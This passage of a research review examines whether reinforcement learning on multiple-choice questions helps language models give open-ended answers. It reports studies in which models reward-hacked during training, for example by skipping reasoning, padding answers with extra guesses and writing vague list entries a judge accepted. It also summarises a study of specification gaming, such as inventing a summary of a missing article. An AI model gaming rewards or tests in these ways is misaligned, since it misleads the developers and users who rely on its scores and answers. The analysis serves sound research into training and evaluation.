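A model that relies on elimination wouldn't collapse like the one that wrote "python", because it still chooses the right letter. Its multiple-choice score could keep rising, and the weakness would appear only on questions without options. Elimination can also teach something useful, since rejecting ciprofloxacin for the pregnant woman takes knowledge that would help a model write a treatment plan. But the model can earn the reward without ever producing nitrofurantoin on its own. Rad and colleagues point out that RLVR can strengthen only the solutions that a model already produces at least occasionally.

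A low rate of spurious rewards doesn't show that a model could have answered without the options. Guo and colleagues treat elimination of weak distractors as a way for flawed reasoning to succeed, but a response that correctly rejects every distractor may contain no errors, and a judge could reasonably call it valid.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) found that rewarding only the final answer can make a model's reasoning less consistent with its answers. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, and tested it on 1,990 multiple-choice and 510 open-ended questions, mostly about mathematics and other academic subjects. An LLM judge checked whether the reasoning's conclusion matched the final answer.

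| | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended, before | Open-ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer disagree | 5.9% | 20.4% | 1.8% | 14.7% |
| Correct answers | 51.8% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 44.7% |
| Correct answers that the reasoning supports | 49.4% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 41.6% |

After training, the model got more multiple-choice questions right, but slightly fewer with reasoning that supported the answer. On open-ended questions, about half of the improvement remained when counting only correct answers that the reasoning supported. In the multiple-choice mismatches, the model typically reasoned to one option and then gave the letter of another, or picked the nearest option. The judge couldn't see the images, so it sometimes wrongly flagged a mismatch when the options appeared only in a picture. Those errors inflate the multiple-choice mismatch figures both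 before and after training, but are unlikely to explain such a large increase in mismatches.

Multiple-choice options can't be the only cause, because mismatches rose almost as much on open-ended questions. The training data also matter. When Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems without images, mismatches fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. The answer to an arithmetic problem is a specific number, which is hard to get right without a sound calculation. But GSM8K also differs from the image questions in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessable answers.

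### Learning the length of the list

Guo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that multiple-choice training teaches habits tied to the format, in an experiment that varied only the number of options. They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, kept the stems and correct answers, and randomly removed distractors to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained models on each version of about 8,000 questions and tested them on every version of the other 1,413. The table shows accuracy for the shortest and longest lists of options.

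| Model | Options in training | Two-option test | Ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No training | 81.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 86.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 83.8% | 67.9% |

Training on two options raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 4.3 points on two-option questions but only 0.3 points when the same questions had ten options. If the training had mainly improved its knowledge or reasoning, both scores should have risen. Training on ten options carried over better, raising the ten-option score by 5.3 points and the two-option score by 1.9.

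One learned habit is a crude preference for certain letters. Guo and colleagues gave the models ten-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to J. Models trained on two options chose A and B too often, while those trained on ten chose the letters about equally. This habit is harmless when there are no letters to choose, but the experiment didn't include questions without options, so it doesn't show how much of the training would remain useful for them.

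Matching the number of options in training to the number in the test recovers some of the loss. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight extra distractors for each two-option training question, its score on the ten-option test rose from 52.4% to 56.1%, still short of the 58.6% it reached when trained with the original ten options. On average across the tests, training Llama on a mix of option counts worked about as well as training it on the best single count.

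### Weak and strong distractors

To test the effect of distractor strength, Guo and colleagues reduced each question to the correct answer and one distractor. They had a model answer the ten-option version eight times and measured a distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. They then trained models with the weakest distractor, the strongest, or one chosen at random. Qwen2-7B scored 39.87% on the ten-option test after training with the weakest distractors and 46.98% with the strongest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.36% with the weakest and 53.22% with the strongest.

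With random distractors, Qwen2-7B scored 46.66% and Llama scored 52.44%, nearly as high as with the strongest distractors. The experiment shows that very weak distractors do harm, but it gives little evidence that the strongest are better than ordinary ones.

Guo and colleagues attribute the harm to poor reward signals. With weak distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt, and their responses became shorter, as would happen if they were learning to skip the reasoning. But this also left them with fewer questions to learn from. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the training reinforced bad reasoning or ran out of difficult questions.

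### Rewriting the distractors

Guo and colleagues' method, Iterative Distractor Curation, replaces weak distractors before training. The model to be trained first answers each question several times, giving only a letter. A distractor counts as effective if the model chooses it at least once. A second model, by default the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, writes replacements for the ineffective ones. Once every distractor is effective, the second model writes a competitor for the weakest, and the method keeps the competitor if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers. After seven rounds, the method selects the version of each question with the largest number of effective distractors. If versions tie, it selects the one that the model to be trained answers correctly least often.

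A new distractor may be correct. In 35,000 rounds of generation for 5,000 MedQA questions, a check for equivalent meanings caught 652 such cases, including "vitamin B1" where the answer was thiamine. The check rejects a distractor only if it means the same thing as the answer. If the generator produced fosfomycin as a distractor for the pregnant woman, the check would accept it because fosfomycin and nitrofurantoin are different drugs. Training would then penalize the model for choosing an acceptable treatment.

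Guo and colleagues trained two models on MedQA with the new distractors and compared them with models trained on the original questions and on three sets of questions without options. The averages cover five medical benchmarks, including PubMedQA, which the table also shows separately.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen2-7B, PubMedQA | Llama 3.1 8B, PubMedQA |
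|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.4% | 48.6% | 69.5% | 78.0% |
| Original multiple-choice questions | 40.9% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Options deleted | 40.8% | 50.5% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| Options deleted, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Rewritten by a model to need no options | 40.4% | 50.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| New distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% | 74.0% | 77.6% |

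Training with the new distractors raised average scores by 3.2 and 3.3 points over the untrained models, but by only 1.7 and 2.5 points over models trained on the original questions. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds. In that repeat, the scores for training on the original questions almost exactly match those of the untrained models in the main results, so it doesn't clearly confirm the smaller gains. In a separate test on law questions, the new distractors beat the original ones by 2.7 points over three runs, but the test set had only about 100 questions.

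None of the five benchmarks is open-ended. Four are multiple-choice exams. In the fifth, PubMedQA, the model answers yes, no or maybe to whether a research finding supports a claim, though Guo and colleagues describe it as a short-answer test. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether better distractors help a model produce a diagnosis or plan.

It also favors training with options. Guo and colleagues attribute Llama's slightly lower PubMedQA score to the models trained without options having practiced a format closer to PubMedQA's. By the same reasoning, the models trained with options had an advantage on the four exams. Llama still did better on average after training on any of the option-free sets than after training on the original questions. Practice at producing answers seems to have improved its ability to choose them, which is the reverse of the transfer in question here.

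### Six stages in the training of Med-RLVR

Zhang and colleagues describe how a model's written reasoning changed while it trained on multiple-choice questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on the MedQA training set for ten passes, without showing it any examples of reasoning. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected reward with a separately trained value function instead of a group average. The model lost a point for breaking the required layout, which had separate sections for thinking and the answer.

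| Stage | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short responses that ignored the required layout |
| 2 | The right layout, with long reasoning about each option |
| 3 | The right layout, with shorter reasoning |
| 4 | The answer itself in the thinking section, with little or no reasoning |
| 5 | Step-by-step reasoning before the thinking section, which contained only the answer |
| 6 | Concise reasoning inside the thinking section again, with some shortcuts remaining |

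Zhang and colleagues regard stages 4 and 5 as reward hacking. In one stage 4 example, the question describes a man with itchy, watery eyes, and the thinking section contains only the statement that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment. They suggest that this happens because there are so few answer options. When they penalized the behavior, the model stated its answer early in other ways. Penalizing wrong answers made the behavior more common and slightly reduced accuracy.

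A model that states the answer at once may not be guessing. If it has learned the usual treatment for itchy eyes, it could name ketotifen without a list of options or much reasoning. The response would look the same if the model had only recognized ketotifen among the five options, so we can't tell from the written reasoning which happened.

Flawed reasoning doesn't always persist, either. The response about the man with chest pain and asthma comes from stage 3, which Zhang and colleagues describe as clear and succinct. By stage 6, the response to the same question was that he needed antiplatelet therapy and that clopidogrel was a common choice. It no longer recommended a beta-blocker, although it still didn't mention his asthma.

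The finished RLVR model beat its supervised counterpart by eight points on MMLU-Pro, while the two did about equally well on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the supervised model had learned shortcuts. But it had also learned to answer without reasoning, whereas the RLVR model reasoned first, so some or all of the lead may come from reasoning during the test. A fairer comparison would have included a supervised model that also reasoned.

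Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of the model checking its own work, and its reasoning was much shorter than is usual in mathematics and programming. They call multiple-choice questions a synthetic setting that doesn't capture the complexity of answering in free text, writing reports or talking to patients.

*Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose reinforcement learning stage also used only multiple-choice questions. Its developers report that the answers were often guessable and that the model could learn to answer correctly without mastering the clinical reasoning. They observed this during training but don't report a measurement of how often it happened.

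### Reasoning training and specification gaming

A model that learns to use shortcuts in training might also look for them in other tasks. Specification gaming means scoring highly by doing something the developers or users didn't intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested for it in eight settings. In one, a model had to summarize several articles and could get full marks by inventing a summary of one that was missing. In another, it answered an exam question after reading that the grader would give the most points to a particular wrong option.

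The study compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model gamed the task more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Across the settings, the increase averaged 301% for programming and 43% for everything else. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since several of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

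Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't determine whether the models had learned to cheat because training rewarded it, or whether their general style of reasoning made them more likely to notice opportunities to cheat. All the models had trained on mathematics and programming, and some had also trained on a broader range of tasks with reward models. No two models differed only in whether their training included multiple-choice questions, so the increase in cheating can't be attributed to those questions.

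## Does the training raise accuracy on short free-form answers?

Two studies trained 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions and then tested them on short free-form answers, with opposite results. Accuracy on these answers fell from 28.5% to 24.7% in the first study, which used questions with images, and rose from 43.2% to 46.3% in the second, which used medical questions. When the studies instead trained models on questions without options, accuracy rose to 34.0% in the first but fell to 25.2% in the second, where the model learned to exploit a loosely written reward.

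### Adding options to questions that never had them

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) first measured how much options help on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that people wrote to be answered without options. They used GPT-4.1 and human review to add five plausible wrong answers to each question. Starting with open-ended questions avoids a weakness of most studies of the format gap, which delete the options from exam questions and make some questions impossible to answer.

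The third column of the table shows what each model would score if it answered the questions it already could and guessed at random on the rest.

| Model | Without options | Expected with six options | Actual with six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 19.2% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 28.3% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 53.3% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 57.5% | 77% |

The models gained 11 to 20 points more than guessing explains. Some of that could come from half-remembered facts that the models recall when they see the options, and some from ruling out options for bad reasons but still reaching the right answer. In one example, a model had to choose a New Zealand actress's date of birth from seven dates. It rejected three dates in June and July for being "too close to the New Year" and then picked the right one, 5 July 1984. In training, this response would earn what Guo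 and colleagues call a spurious reward.

### Rewriting questions so that a program can still check them

Liu, Li and colleagues then built a method called ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM) to turn multiple-choice questions into open ones without losing the automatic check. A simple rule first picks out questions with numerical answers, and a language model sorts the others into three groups, each rewritten in its own way.

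| Type of question | Rewritten version | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Number | States the units and layout, such as two numbers separated by a comma | A program compares the numbers |
| Keyword | Comes with a list of accepted variants, such as "BMW" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke" | A program looks for a match |
| Short statement | "Goya created this work while" becomes a question about the position he held at the time | An LLM judge compares the answer with the reference |
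| Question that depends on its options | Turns each option into a statement to mark true or false | A program compares the two lists |

The question about the pregnant woman would probably go into the last group, because it has more than one acceptable answer. That keeps the question fair. The model must judge each option instead of picking the best one, but it still sees the options, so it doesn't have to produce nitrofurantoin from memory.

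Programs can check between 72% and 96% of the rewritten questions, depending on the benchmark. Combining these programs with an LLM judge graded 98.5% of a sample of 600 responses correctly, compared with 97.3% for an LLM judge alone. Strong models did worse on the rewritten questions. GPT-5 fell from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. When models had to mark each option true or false, they marked more than one option true in most of their wrong answers. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that a model can pick the right option and still be willing to accept wrong ones.

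### What training with the options did

Liu, Li and colleagues took about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ViRL, a collection of visual reasoning problems. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, sampling eight responses per question and going through the data up to ten times. One run kept the options and rewarded choosing the right letter. Another used the ReVeL versions of the questions. Two more runs added the questions in ViRL that were already open-ended. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks, each in its original and rewritten forms.

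| Training questions | 3B, with options | 3B, open-ended | 7B, with options | 7B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple-choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple-choice plus ViRL's open questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |
| Rewritten plus ViRL's open questions | 40.9% | 27.2% | 46.5% | 33.0% |

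Training on multiple-choice questions lowered open-ended accuracy by 1.6 points for the smaller model and 3.8 points for the larger one. Training on questions rewritten without options raised it by 6.7 and 5.5 points, which is the gain of "about six percentage points" in the paper's abstract. The models trained without options therefore scored 8.3 and 9.3 points higher than those trained with them. Leaving out the options during training lowered accuracy on the original multiple-choice tests by at most one point.

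The 7-billion-parameter model's loss came almost entirely from two benchmarks. It lost 6.6 points on both MMMU and the text-only MMLU-Pro, but only about one point on each of the others. With 900 and 1,000 questions, drops of that size are roughly three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The 3-billion-parameter model declined on all four benchmarks, but on three of them the change was small enough to be noise. Adding some open questions to the multiple-choice ones removed the loss in both models, so a developer who trains on a mixture of formats may never see it.

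### Two baselines for the same model

The paper reports two open-ended MMMU scores for the same untrained 7-billion-parameter model, 21.4% in an early experiment and 31.9% in the main comparison. The early experiment seems to have used only the questions that still make sense when the options are deleted, which is 44% of MMMU and 49% of MMLU-Pro. The main comparison used the ReVeL versions, which could well explain the higher score because they specify the form of the answer, accept several wordings, and include the true-or-false lists.

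Multiple-choice training lowered the open-ended score on both versions, but by different amounts.

| Benchmark and model | Options deleted | Rewritten by ReVeL |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU, 3B | 11.8% to 11.6% | 23.3% to 22.0% |
| MMMU, 7B | 21.4% to 17.1% | 31.9% to 25.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 3B | 21.1% to 20.4% | 29.6% to 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 7B | 27.6% to 27.0% | 39.0% to 32.4% |

When the options were only deleted, three of the four losses were below one point. The large MMLU-Pro loss appears only on the rewritten questions, which ask for a particular layout. This loss may therefore be partly because the model follows such instructions less often after training on thousands of questions answered with a single letter. Its ability to find the answer may have changed less.

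By the same reasoning, training on rewritten questions deserves less credit, because the model trained that way practiced exactly the answer layouts that the test required. EMMA, a set of physics and chemistry questions with images, shows this most clearly. Half of its rewritten questions are true-or-false lists, and the smaller model's score on all of EMMA rose from 5.7% to 18.6%. The ranking is the same without EMMA, with the larger model averaging 34.6% before training, 29.9% after multiple-choice training and 39.6% after training on rewritten questions. But a test in layouts that neither kind of training had used would have been more convincing.

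These detailed results come from the November 2025 first version of *Beyond Multiple Choice*. The version published at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, has a new subtitle and the same headline figures in its abstract.

### Medical questions in three formats

Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, ran a similar comparison on medical text and found a small positive transfer. They were mainly interested in ranked lists, since doctors usually consider several diagnoses in order of likelihood. They trained separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to choose a letter, give one short answer, or write a ranked list. The training set had 19,778 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote 14,382 of them to work without options and dropped the rest as unsuitable. Each run used GRPO, with eight responses per question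 and two passes through the data.

The researchers tried three rewards for lists. Suppose the model puts nitrofurantoin, the reference answer, third in its list for the pregnant woman. The first reward is 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the list, so the model gets 1. The second is 1 divided by the answer's position, so the model gets 1/3. The third uses the same formula but has an LLM judge look for the answer, so a differently worded match still counts.

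The scores below are averages over four medical benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini judged the short answers and the lists, and a list counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it.

| Training | With options | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.43% | 43.19% | 39.96% |
| Multiple choice | 39.34% | 46.33% | 40.06% |
| Short answers | 36.80% | 25.22% | 3.59% |
| Lists, answer anywhere | 22.40% | 19.01% | 56.61% |
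| Lists, paid by position | 18.23% | 21.90% | 61.60% |
| Lists, paid by position with a judge | 20.49% | 30.36% | 60.90% |

Multiple-choice training raised short-answer accuracy by 3.1 points and did not change scores on ranked lists. The 26-point gain on multiple-choice questions is much less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model scored below chance. It must often have failed to give its answer letter in the required form. It scored 17.99% on MedQA in this study, while another team reports 61.51% for the same model.

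The short-answer gain is small but fairly steady. Taveekitworachai and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice training with four changes to the set-up, such as a different prompt or twice as many passes. Short-answer accuracy ended between 44.6% and 46.2%, always above the starting point. Asking the untrained model to reason first gave only 43.35%, so that prompt alone doesn't account for the gain.

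One of the four benchmarks, MedMCQA, looks faulty, however. When given the options, none of the 15 models tested without further training reached the 25% expected from blind guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.78% on MedMCQA but 94.34% on MedQA. Errors in the answer key or in reading the models' answers would explain this, and if the key is wrong, some of the short-answer references are wrong too. Such errors would lower every model's scores but would hardly favor the trained model. The low MedMCQA scores also make the drop from multiple-choice to short-answer accuracy look smaller. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop is 9 points over all four benchmarks and 21 points without MedMCQA, and the larger figure is close to the drops in other medical studies.

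### The same training from other starting points

The effect of multiple-choice training depends heavily on the starting model. Taveekitworachai and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other models, three of which already had some reasoning training. The table gives each model's short-answer accuracy.

| Starting model | Before | After multiple-choice training | After short-answer training |
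|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.19% | 46.33% | 25.22% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.66% | 36.45% | 27.60% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.22% | 46.05% | 44.97% |
| OpenThinker3 7B (general reasoning) | 31.03% | 40.85% | 39.78% |
| m1 7B (medical reasoning) | 38.97% | 41.67% | 45.54% |
| AlphaMed 7B (medical reasoning) | 9.46% | 18.64% | 38.35% |

Training changed accuracy on short free-form answers by between −1.2 and +9.8 points, depending on the model. The two models with the lowest starting scores gained the most, and at least one of those gains probably came from fewer answers being cut off. OpenThinker3 wrote about 4,300 tokens per short answer before training, with a limit of 8,192, so some of its answers must have been cut off before reaching a conclusion. After training, it wrote about 1,400. The three models without the kind of earlier training OpenThinker3 had changed by +3.1, +0.8 and −1.2 points.

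Multiple-choice training had a less predictable effect on ranked-list answers. Accuracy rose by two to five points for Qwen3 and OpenThinker3 but fell by four to six points for m1 and the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

### Why short-answer training failed

Training on short answers made the model much worse at them because an answer earned full marks whenever it contained the reference answer. For example, "ampicillin, nitrofurantoin or fosfomycin" would earn full marks on the question about the pregnant woman. The model learned to put several answers in the box meant for one, which lowered its test score because the judge was instructed to reject such answers. It also put several answers in single entries of its lists, which explains most of the collapse to 3.59%.

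The figure of 25.22% therefore says little about whether options help a model learn. A better comparison comes from an experiment that Taveekitworachai and colleagues ran for another purpose. Some of their models had learned to write lists with hundreds of entries, so they multiplied the list reward by a penalty for length:

penalty factor = max(0, 1 − λ(*L* − 1))

Here *L* is the number of entries and λ sets how strict the penalty is. With λ = 0.3, a correct list of two entries keeps 70% of its reward, one of three keeps 40%, and one of five gets nothing. The models soon wrote lists with little more than one entry on average, so this was effectively short-answer training without the loophole. Five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, trained with λ from 0.1 to 0.9, scored between 46.1% and 48.3% on short answers, compared with 46.3% after multiple-choice training. For this model,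 training without options worked about as well as training with them, and perhaps slightly better, when the reward penalized longer lists.

The result doesn't hold for every model. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, trained with the simplest list reward and a penalty of 0.3, scored 30.1% on short answers, down from 35.7% before training. Single runs also seem to vary a lot. The paper gives two short-answer scores, 21.90% and 34.55%, for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with a position-based list reward and no penalty. Unless some setting differed between them, a three-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence.

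### Lists, and learning multiple choice first

Training with list rewards raised accuracy on list answers from about 40% to as much as 61.6%, though a longer list has more chances to include the right answer. The untrained model wrote 2.4 entries on average, and the model with the highest accuracy wrote 17. The model trained with a judge-based reward reached almost the same accuracy with 4.5 entries and placed the right answer higher in the list. But the judge needed careful instructions. When the researchers gave it a simpler prompt, the model learned to write vague or grouped entries that the judge accepted, and accuracy on the stricter final test fell from 60.9% to 31.8%.

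Taveekitworachai and colleagues recommend training on multiple choice first, then on lists. Their evidence is AlphaMed, which had already been trained on multiple choice. Its score on lists rose from 19.25% to 57.29% when they trained it with the simplest list reward. It wrote about five entries per list, while four other models trained with the same reward averaged more than 700.

The comparison with those four models is misleading, because AlphaMed was itself trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. When Qwen2.5 was trained directly on lists with the same reward, it reached 56.61% with about six entries per list. Training on multiple choice first therefore made almost no difference to list performance, but it did help the model keep its other abilities. After list training, AlphaMed scored 38.4% on multiple-choice questions and 25.4% on short answers, compared with 22.4% and 19.0%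 for the Qwen2.5 model trained only on lists. Mixing the two kinds of question in one run produced a higher short-answer score, 46.9%.

### When several answers are right

Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested how far a single reference answer understates a model's accuracy. They regraded the answer lists from their judge-trained model on a version of MedQA in which experts had marked every acceptable answer. The model's list contained the official answer for 233 of 1,149 questions. For another 43, it missed the official answer but contained another that the experts accepted. Counting these would raise accuracy from about 20% to 24%. Both figures are low because the test required an exact match in wording.

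Of the 233 lists with the official answer, 133 contained every answer that the experts had accepted. But 78 of those 133 were for questions with only one acceptable answer, so the model gave a complete set of several valid answers in just 55 cases. The regrading covers one model at one time, so it can't show whether multiple-choice training makes a model more or less likely to produce alternative answers. It does suggest that correct answers other than the official one account for a few points of the error in this test, but not most of it.

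### The puzzle of AlphaMed

AlphaMed's result is the most worrying. It was trained from the same starting point and on the same multiple-choice questions as the model that improved to 46.33%, but it answered only 9.46% of the short-answer questions correctly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, built AlphaMed to show that a model can learn medical reasoning from multiple-choice questions alone, without examples of reasoning to copy. The reward was 1 if the response ended with the right letter in a box and 0 otherwise. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 58.72% to 76.19% on MedQA. The 70-billion-parameter version's rose from 21.32% to 32.56% on MedXpertQA, a much harder exam that was not part of its training. The developers did not test open-ended answers, which they name as a limitation.

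AlphaMed's published responses suggest that it does more than guess. One question describes a three-year-old boy with a barking cough and asks what a chest X-ray is likely to show. AlphaMed identified croup, explained where the airway narrows, and named the "steeple sign" before going through the options. It could see the options, so it might not have named the sign without them, but a model that can reason this way should get more than one in ten short answers right.

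Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest two possible causes. AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps as their model, and it had no extra reward for correct formatting. They tested both, along with the effect of the training prompt, by changing their own multiple-choice run. When they changed the prompt, they also dropped the formatting reward, because the new prompts no longer asked for that format.

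| Change to the multiple-choice training | Short-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.33% |
| No reward for layout | 46.24% |
| Four passes through the data instead of two | 45.07% |
| No instructions in the prompt, and no reward for layout | 46.12% |
| Instructions that don't ask for reasoning, and no reward for layout | 44.59% |

None of these changes comes close to reproducing the collapse. The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much each model trained. AlphaMed's 300 steps used 64 questions each, or 19,200 in total, about one pass through the data. The other model made two passes in fewer but larger steps, so it trained on about twice as many questions, counting repeats. A combination of changes could still have caused the collapse, as could something nobody varied, such as the learning rate.

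AlphaMed probably still had most of the knowledge that seemed to be missing from its short answers. When the test prompt asked it to reason first, its short-answer accuracy rose from 9.46% to 24.46%, while the same request barely helped its starting model. A further round of training on short answers raised AlphaMed's accuracy to 38.35%, despite the loophole in that reward. This closed 29 of the 34 points by which it had trailed its starting model. The extra training could have taught it some medicine, since it included thousands of questions from the same exams as two of the tests. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers a model already gives sometimes, and the starting model gained nothing from training on the same questions.

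On this reading, AlphaMed stopped stating its answers in words because its training had rewarded only a boxed letter. A model that boxes a letter when there are no options gets no credit, however good its reasoning. Taveekitworachai and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the explanation remains a guess, but it would fit their results for supervised training. A model that had learned to write lists by imitation kept writing them whatever the question, and scored 1.15% on short answers. Multiple-choice options can't have been the cause, because it had never trained on them. A model that imitated a stronger model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions scored 48.04% on short answers, higher than any model trained by reinforcement learning on multiple choice alone.

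If a model answers a patient's question with a letter instead of a drug name, the answer doesn't help the patient, even if the model could have named the drug. But the habit of answering in words is much easier to restore than lost knowledge. Developers who test only on multiple-choice exams would never notice that the model had lost this habit.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two main comparisons differ in almost everything except the method of training and the family of models.

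| | Liu, Li and colleagues | Taveekitworachai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B and 7B | Mainly Qwen2.5 7B, with five others |
| Subject | Visual reasoning and academic questions | Medical exams, text only |
| Multiple-choice training | About 5,000 questions, up to ten passes | 19,778 questions, two passes |
| Reward without options | A check suited to each question | Paid if the reference appeared anywhere in the answer |
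| Grading of the test | Mostly by rules | By an LLM judge |
| Transfer from multiple choice, 7B | −3.8 points | +3.1 points |

The vision model lost as much accuracy on the text-only MMLU-Pro as on MMMU, so images in the test can't fully explain the loss. Training on images might still matter, because a model may be able to choose between options without using much detail from the picture.

Strict grading is also an incomplete explanation. It probably added to the losses in the first study, because rule-based grading can mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. But Taveekitworachai and colleagues also measured exact matches, which allow no change in wording, and that score rose too, from 7.90% to 9.96%.

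Repetition seems a better explanation, because ten passes through 5,000 questions gave the vision model many more chances to learn the quirks of those questions and their options than two passes through a set four times as large. Nobody has tested this directly. In the medical study, short-answer accuracy fell by 1.3 points when the number of passes was doubled, which is consistent with this explanation but small enough to be chance.

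The disagreement about training without options is easier to explain, because the two studies used different rewards. Liu, Li and colleagues saw a large improvement with a reward that was hard to cheat. Taveekitworachai and colleagues saw a large decline with one that was easy to cheat, but the decline disappeared in the same model when they added a length penalty to discourage extra answers. When the reward was hard to cheat, training without options worked about as well as multiple-choice training or better for the 7-billion-parameter models in both studies. It worked less well for the 3-billion-parameter model in the medical study, which scored 30.1% on short answers after training with the length penalty and 36.5% after multiple-choice training.

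### What sizes of model have been tested

The models in these two training comparisons had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter AlphaMed on multiple choice, and Guo and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters, but both teams tested their models on questions with a fixed set of answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) studied how gains in mathematics and programming carry over to open-ended chat in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but its training did not isolate multiple choice.

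Larger models could gain more or less than smaller ones. They tend to follow format instructions more reliably, so they may be less likely to stop answering in words. They also start with more knowledge that training could bring out. But a model that already scores 90% with options makes few mistakes to learn from, even if it still gets many of the same questions wrong without the options.

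## Does the training improve advice, plans and conversation?

Besides naming a drug, a doctor advising the pregnant woman with a bladder infection has to pick out what matters in her case, ask about allergies, say what is uncertain, put the steps in a sensible order, and explain them in words she can follow. A reward for choosing the right letter doesn't directly score any of these other skills. The exam question's author has also done part of the work already by choosing which facts to include. Training on such questions can improve long answers only indirectly, for example by strengthening the knowledge and reasoning behind them.

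Training on multiple-choice questions seems to improve health advice only slightly. In the most direct test, training on medical exam questions more than doubled a model's score on one exam but raised its score for health conversations by only two points. Training on mathematics problems has improved general conversation much more, though mainly in models that had not yet learned to act as assistants.

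### Mathematics training and general conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin and colleagues trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, varying the prompts and the reward separately. The prompts were 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 5,000 questions from the web (mostly on science and engineering), or 5,000 open-ended chat requests. For the first two sets, the reward came either from a verifier, which checked the final answer, or from a reward model. Chat requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score them. Every run used PPO and went through its prompts 15 times.

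Two benchmarks measured conversation quality. In AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge compares the model's replies to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for reply length. Arena-Hard is similar but uses 500 prompts and compares the replies with those of an older GPT-4. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| Training prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
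|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 4.3% | 26.5% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 29.9% | 64.2% | 79.8% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 35.1% | 65.9% | 77.6% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3% | 65.8% | 78.8% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 47.8% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 54.0% | 76.6% | 78.6% |
| Chat | Reward model | 61.2% | 79.4% | 79.2% |

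Training on mathematics with a verifier improved conversation substantially, although the reward depended only on the final answer. On AlpacaEval, the gain was 45% as large as the gain from chat training, and on Arena-Hard it was 71% as large. Chat training improved MATH500 scores about as much as mathematics training did.

The benefit of the verifier then leveled off. The mathematics run scored 27.2% on AlpacaEval after five passes through the data, 29.7% after ten and 29.9% after fifteen. More questions didn't help much either. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a verifier on about 230,000 web questions, scored 30.3%. Training the base model with a reward model on only about 1,000 chat requests raised its score to 34.8%.

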